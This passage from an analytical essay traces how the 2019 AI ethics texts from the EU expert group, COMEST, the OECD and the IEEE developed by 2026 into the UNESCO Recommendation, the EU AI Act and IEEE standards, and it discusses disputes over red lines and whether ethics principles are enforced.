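The critical concerns began as stricter "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the EU group, had the task of drafting them. His list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and, in principle, systems that people can no longer understand or control.

On the day the guidelines came out, Metzinger wrote in *Ethics washing made in Europe* that the group's chairman, a former Nokia executive, had asked him to take out the word "non-negotiable". Many industry representatives then insisted on removing "red lines" as well. By his account, the group deleted three of the prohibitions on the list and watered down the rest. He called the result ethical white-washing. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2019) shared Metzinger's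 disappointment. The two had worked together on passages that did not make the final version.

Metzinger blamed the group's composition. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* counts 23 of the 52 members as coming from companies, not including those from lobbying associations. That is 44%, a large share for an ethics panel but not a majority. In extracts published in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger calls the guidelines a compromise of which he is "not proud" but also the best text on the subject in the world.

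Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE and helped lead the work on the assessment list, saw the process differently. In the association's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she called the result a "breakthrough" by a very diverse group. Her comment answers the complaint about membership but not the one about prohibitions.

A better reply is that the guidelines themselves treat some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute and not to be balanced against other interests. Where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, a system "should not proceed in that form". In slides dated three weeks before publication, Metzinger (2019) acknowledged that such situations can arise, directly below his complaint that the red lines had gone. Because the guidelines were voluntary, a red line could not have banned anything, and a company willing to ignore the guidelines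 would have ignored it too.

The reply is only partly convincing. Under a rule about trade-offs, the people who want to build a citizen-scoring system decide first whether the trade-off is acceptable, whereas with a named prohibition everyone knows in advance that a government should not score its citizens. A list of prohibitions would also have given lawmakers a starting point. Access Now, which had a member in the group, still considered the work of setting prohibitions unfinished and urged the Commission to set red lines for Europe.

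Neither of COMEST's lists names a use of AI that should be banned. The IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* asks governments and industry to identify decisions that people should never delegate to machines, but does not name any itself.

### Did the others neglect COMEST's themes?

COMEST presented its approach as a complement to texts that paid less attention to culture, education, science and communication. The IEEE report is the strongest evidence against this claim. It has a chapter of almost thirty pages on AI for sustainable development, and another that draws on Buddhism, Confucianism, Japanese Shinto and the African tradition of Ubuntu as well as Western philosophy. The report also calls for ethics education for the public and for lawmakers. COMEST knew the IEEE initiative's work and borrowed the idea of ethically aligned design for its own study.

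On the environment, COMEST's claim became less accurate within weeks. The ten requirements in the High-Level Expert Group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines* (2018), the version COMEST could read, did not include the environment. The seven requirements in the final version did, and the group now wanted developers to examine a system's whole supply chain and the energy used in training. This is close to COMEST's request for an assessment of the full production cycle.

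The claim is stronger on culture. Ethically Aligned Design, the IEEE text, discusses culture mostly in terms of whose values engineers should build into a machine. It advises designers to notice their own cultural assumptions and respect the norms of the community that will use the system. COMEST was also worried about how machines affect cultures, for example when translation software handles a small language badly. An engineer could follow the IEEE advice carefully, build a translation system that respects every local custom, and still leave out the languages with too little text to train on.

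Gender, Africa and peace fall in between. The OECD wants AI to reduce gender inequality, and the IEEE text cites the UN convention on discrimination against women, but neither has anything as specific as COMEST's objection to obedient female voices in digital assistants. Of the four, only COMEST gave Africa its own entry.

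## What became of the four texts, 2019 to 2026

COMEST wanted a Recommendation, and UNESCO wrote one after the General Conference told the Director-General in November 2019 to prepare it within two years. The OECD revised its principles, the EU passed a law that refers to its expert group's guidelines, and the IEEE published technical standards on several subjects from its report.

### How UNESCO wrote its Recommendation

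In March 2020 the Director-General set up an expert group, which worked online because of the pandemic and had a first version by early May. According to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the consultation that summer drew more than 800 online responses and about a thousand participants in meetings and workshops, and produced over 50,000 comments. The experts finished their revision by 7 September, about a month after they started it, so they are unlikely to have weighed each comment.

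A committee of technical and legal experts chosen by the member states then revised the draft again (Kaushik, 2021). The text it approved, UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), is dated 25 June 2021. All 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on 23 November.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws explicitly on the COMEST study. In paragraph 3, the member states single out education, science, culture and communication, "as explored in" the study. They also repeat its point that AI affects the concepts of scientific understanding and explanation. The preamble of the experts' draft named the EU guidelines, the OECD principles and the IEEE's work, but the adopted preamble refers only generally to other initiatives.

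Several passages became weaker between the experts' draft and the adopted text. States now apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis", a phrase missing from the draft. The adopted text drops a call for an international legal framework for co-operation and changes the most advanced countries' "obligation" of solidarity with the least advanced to a "responsibility". The experts had also included sexual orientation and gender identity in their lists of grounds for equal treatment. The adopted lists omit both, although they end with "any other grounds". COMEST had objected to systems that exclude transgender people, and on this point the final text is vaguer than either the study or the draft.

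Other passages became stronger. Paragraph 26 now states that nobody should use AI for "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", which the same paragraph of the draft did not. The final text also states that people should not, as a rule, hand life and death decisions over to AI systems, and should not use AI where it does disproportionate harm to the environment. It is surprising that 193 governments accepted any red lines after the EU group's dispute over them, though the voluntary wording probably made it easier.

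### COMEST's two lists in the final text

The Recommendation has four values, which are broad ideals; ten principles, which make the values more specific; and eleven policy areas, which set out what governments should do. The table shows where COMEST's twelve principles and eight concerns ended up.

| COMEST, 2019 | UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 |
|---|---|
| Human rights | Value |
| Inclusiveness | Value, and part of the fairness principle |
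| Flourishing | No heading for people's flourishing; quality of life comes under human dignity |
| Autonomy | Principle of human oversight and determination |
| Explainability, transparency | One joint principle |
| Awareness and literacy | Principle |
| Responsibility, accountability | One joint principle |
| Democracy | No heading |
| Good governance | Principle and policy area, both broader |
| Sustainability | Principle |
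| Education, science | One joint policy area |
| Culture | Policy area |
| Communication and information | Policy area |
| Peace | Value |
| Africa | No heading |
| Gender | Policy area |
| Environment | Value and policy area |

Most of COMEST's principles survived in some form. Human rights and inclusiveness moved up from principles to values, as UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020) had proposed to the experts. Most of the eight concerns became policy areas, which made them more concrete. On gender, for example, governments should prevent bias, set aside money in their budgets for gender-responsive schemes, and include a gender action plan in their digital policies.

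The Recommendation has principles on privacy and safety, the two big omissions from COMEST's list. The safety principle is short, but the policy area on health goes further and says governments should regulate medical AI so that it is "scientifically and medically proven". A hospital that followed the Recommendation could not buy a diagnostic program without evidence that it works.

UNESCO dropped COMEST's call for human control "at all times". People may choose to cede control in limited contexts, but an AI system can never take over their ultimate responsibility. It should always be possible to trace that responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity, though which one is still open. "AI actors", a term covering everyone from researchers to end-users, are liable according to their role.

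COMEST's approach is clearest in the policy area on culture. Under that policy area, governments should examine whether translation software and voice assistants could hasten the disappearance of endangered languages. They should also work with technology companies to make local content easier to find through recommendation systems, and assess how AI affects the owners of works that developers use for training.

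The Recommendation dropped COMEST's separate entry on Africa and refers throughout to low- and middle-income countries, with special attention to the least developed, landlocked and small island states. This covers more countries that had little say in the debate, but it addresses particular African problems even less than COMEST's five paragraphs did.

### The OECD's revisions of 2023 and 2024

In November 2023 the OECD Council updated its definition of an AI system to make clear that it covers generative AI, meaning programs that produce text, images or other content. The 2019 definition referred to objectives set by humans, while the updated one refers to "explicit or implicit" objectives and includes "content" among the outputs.

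Ministers revised the OECD principles in May 2024. The first principle now names environmental sustainability as an aim, a small change because the 2019 version already included sustainable development and the protection of natural environments. The change on disinformation matters more. Under the new wording, developers and operators should address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression. There should also be mechanisms, where technically feasible, to strengthen the integrity of information.

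COMEST had stressed both the environment and disinformation five years earlier, but there is no evidence that the OECD took these topics from COMEST's study. The OECD says it made the environmental change because environmental sustainability had grown more important, and the disinformation change because of generative AI.

Under a new provision in the safety principle, people should be able to safely override, repair or decommission systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. This is firmer than the 2019 wording on human control, though it applies only "as appropriate".

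Under the revised OECD text, the bank should now give the rejected loan applicant plain information about the sources of the data as well as the factors and logic behind the output, but only "where feasible and useful". A separate clause still calls for giving her enough information to challenge the result. The text still does not mention culture.

### From the EU guidelines to the AI Act

The EU group tested its assessment list with more than 350 organisations and published a revised version in July 2020, with an online tool. The list kept the seven requirements and remained voluntary, so a company with poor answers could still sell its product.

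The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is binding. Its recital 27 cites the 2019 guidelines and lists their seven requirements as non-binding principles. Recitals explain a law without creating duties, and the Act otherwise uses the guidelines only in voluntary codes of conduct under Article 95. But several of the requirements appear in substance in the binding articles. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those banks use to assess borrowers, have duties on risk management, data quality, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

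Environmental well-being, one of COMEST's main themes, has little legal force in the EU, the least of the seven requirements. The AI Act leaves it mostly to voluntary codes, although developers of general-purpose models must document energy consumption.

The Act protects the applicant better than any of the 2019 texts. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the part that a high-risk system played in certain decisions with serious effects on them. Article 14, on oversight, partly addresses COMEST's doubt about the person in the loop. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for the tendency to trust it too much, and override the system.

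The Act also settled part of the dispute over red lines. It bans social scoring, one of the uses on Thomas Metzinger's original list. It does not cover autonomous weapons, because it exempts systems used only for military purposes. Nor does it ban a system merely because people cannot fully understand it.

The Act's bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. Under the 2024 timetable, most of the remaining rules, including those for high-risk systems such as credit scoring, were to follow on 2 August 2026, with an extra year for AI built into regulated products. The high-risk rules are the ones closest to the guidelines. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and to August 2028 for products, arguing that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed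 to comply.

### The IEEE 7000 standards

The IEEE initiative was already working on standards before the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* came out. Work on the main one, IEEE 7000, began in 2016, and the IEEE published it in 2021. It sets out a process in which engineers ask the people whom a system will affect what they value, rank those values, and turn them into requirements that the design team can trace and test. For example, if care home residents most want privacy in the bathroom, that becomes a requirement for where a care robot may go and what it may record.

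A team can follow the IEEE 7000 process faithfully and still build something objectionable, because the standard sets no minimum for how private or fair the result must be. Its advantage over a principle is that an auditor can check whether the team followed the process.

IEEE 7001, also from 2021, is closer to the wording of the 2019 report. It defines levels of transparency, from zero to five, for different groups such as users, certifiers and accident investigators. At one of the middle levels, a user can ask a robot to explain what it just did, much like the button in the 2019 report. A buyer can write "level 3 for users" into a contract, which is much harder with the wording of the 2019 principle. Other standards in the series cover well-being, data privacy and algorithmic bias. All of them are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

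### Who uses the texts

The number of governments that adhere to the OECD principles has grown slowly, from 42 in 2019 to 47 in December 2026. The OECD's definition of AI has spread more widely. The OECD lists the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations among those that use it in laws, regulatory frameworks or guidance, and Article 3 of the EU's AI Act follows it almost word for word. A shared definition helps companies that work in several countries, but it is little evidence that governments agree on ethics, since they can define AI identically and still regulate it very differently.

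UNESCO's main tool is a readiness assessment, which examines whether a country has the laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure to apply the Recommendation. UNESCO launched it in December 2022 with a companion tool for ethical impact assessment. Chile was the first country to complete the readiness assessment. The Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial, a regional index of AI development, counted about 50 countries working with the method, including 14 in Latin America. The count predates Uruguay's report and includes countries that had only begun the assessment.

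More countries have reported since. UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) came out in November, and Laos launched its report in January 2026 and India in February. Kazakhstan began its assessment in May 2026, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026).

These reports can be frank. The summary in the OECD policy database's entry *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) notes that Cambodia has no final national AI strategy and that its institutions are fragmented. But governments help to produce the reports. UNESCO wrote India's with the government's IndiaAI Mission. Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026) reports that more than 600 people from government, universities, industry and civil society took part.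 Wide consultation helps to find gaps in the law, but it does not replace an outside check on how ministries use AI.

African governments have started to write their own texts. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, count about 13 African countries with AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025. They also observe that the OECD principles and the AI Act are gaining influence without the involvement of most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The African Union's strategy of July 2024, to which dozens of experts from across the continent contributed, names environmental risks and risks to African values among its four main kinds of risk. The strategy is closer to what COMEST meant by developing countries' own priorities than anything UNESCO could draft itself.

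The United States left UNESCO at the end of 2018, two months before the COMEST study, and so had no vote on the Recommendation. It rejoined in July 2023 but announced in July 2025 that it would leave again on 31 December 2026. After that, many of the largest AI companies will again be based in a country outside UNESCO, which is supposed to make the Recommendation universal. The United States remains a member of the OECD and an adherent to the OECD principles.

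### Do principles change anything?

Critics almost immediately questioned how the principles would be enforced. In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued that principles work in medicine because doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a long professional tradition, tested ways of putting principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. AI developers, he argued, had less of each. Programmers, for example, have no licence that can be revoked, as a doctor's can be for ignoring medical ethics.

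In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), the German ethicist Thilo Hagendorff compared 22 guidelines and complained that breaking them usually had no consequences. He cited a 2018 experiment in which Andrew McNamara and two colleagues gave 63 students and 105 professional software developers ethical dilemmas from their field. Those who had seen a professional code of ethics answered much the same as those who had not. This is good evidence that reading a code does little by itself, but the experiment did not test what happens when an employer, customer or regulator insists on the code.

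UNESCO's 2020 working paper gave the drafters a list of questions adapted from Mittelstadt, including "What if recommendations are not applied?" The Recommendation contains no real answer to that question, because states report on themselves.

The AI Act is the strongest answer to the criticisms by Mittelstadt and Hagendorff, because a company that breaks one of its bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But legislators gave the Act this force, and although one of its recitals refers to the guidelines, that does not prove that the EU would have passed a weaker law without them. The IEEE standards provide some of the tested methods that Mittelstadt found missing, at least for companies that choose to use them.

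There is much less evidence of the texts' effects than of their adoption. The OECD's 2024 review concluded that governments were implementing the principles and found them a useful reference, but the committee responsible for the principles wrote the review. The number of adherents and readiness reports shows that governments pay attention. Finding out whether bank applicants are better off would require comparing what banks told them before and after the rules changed.
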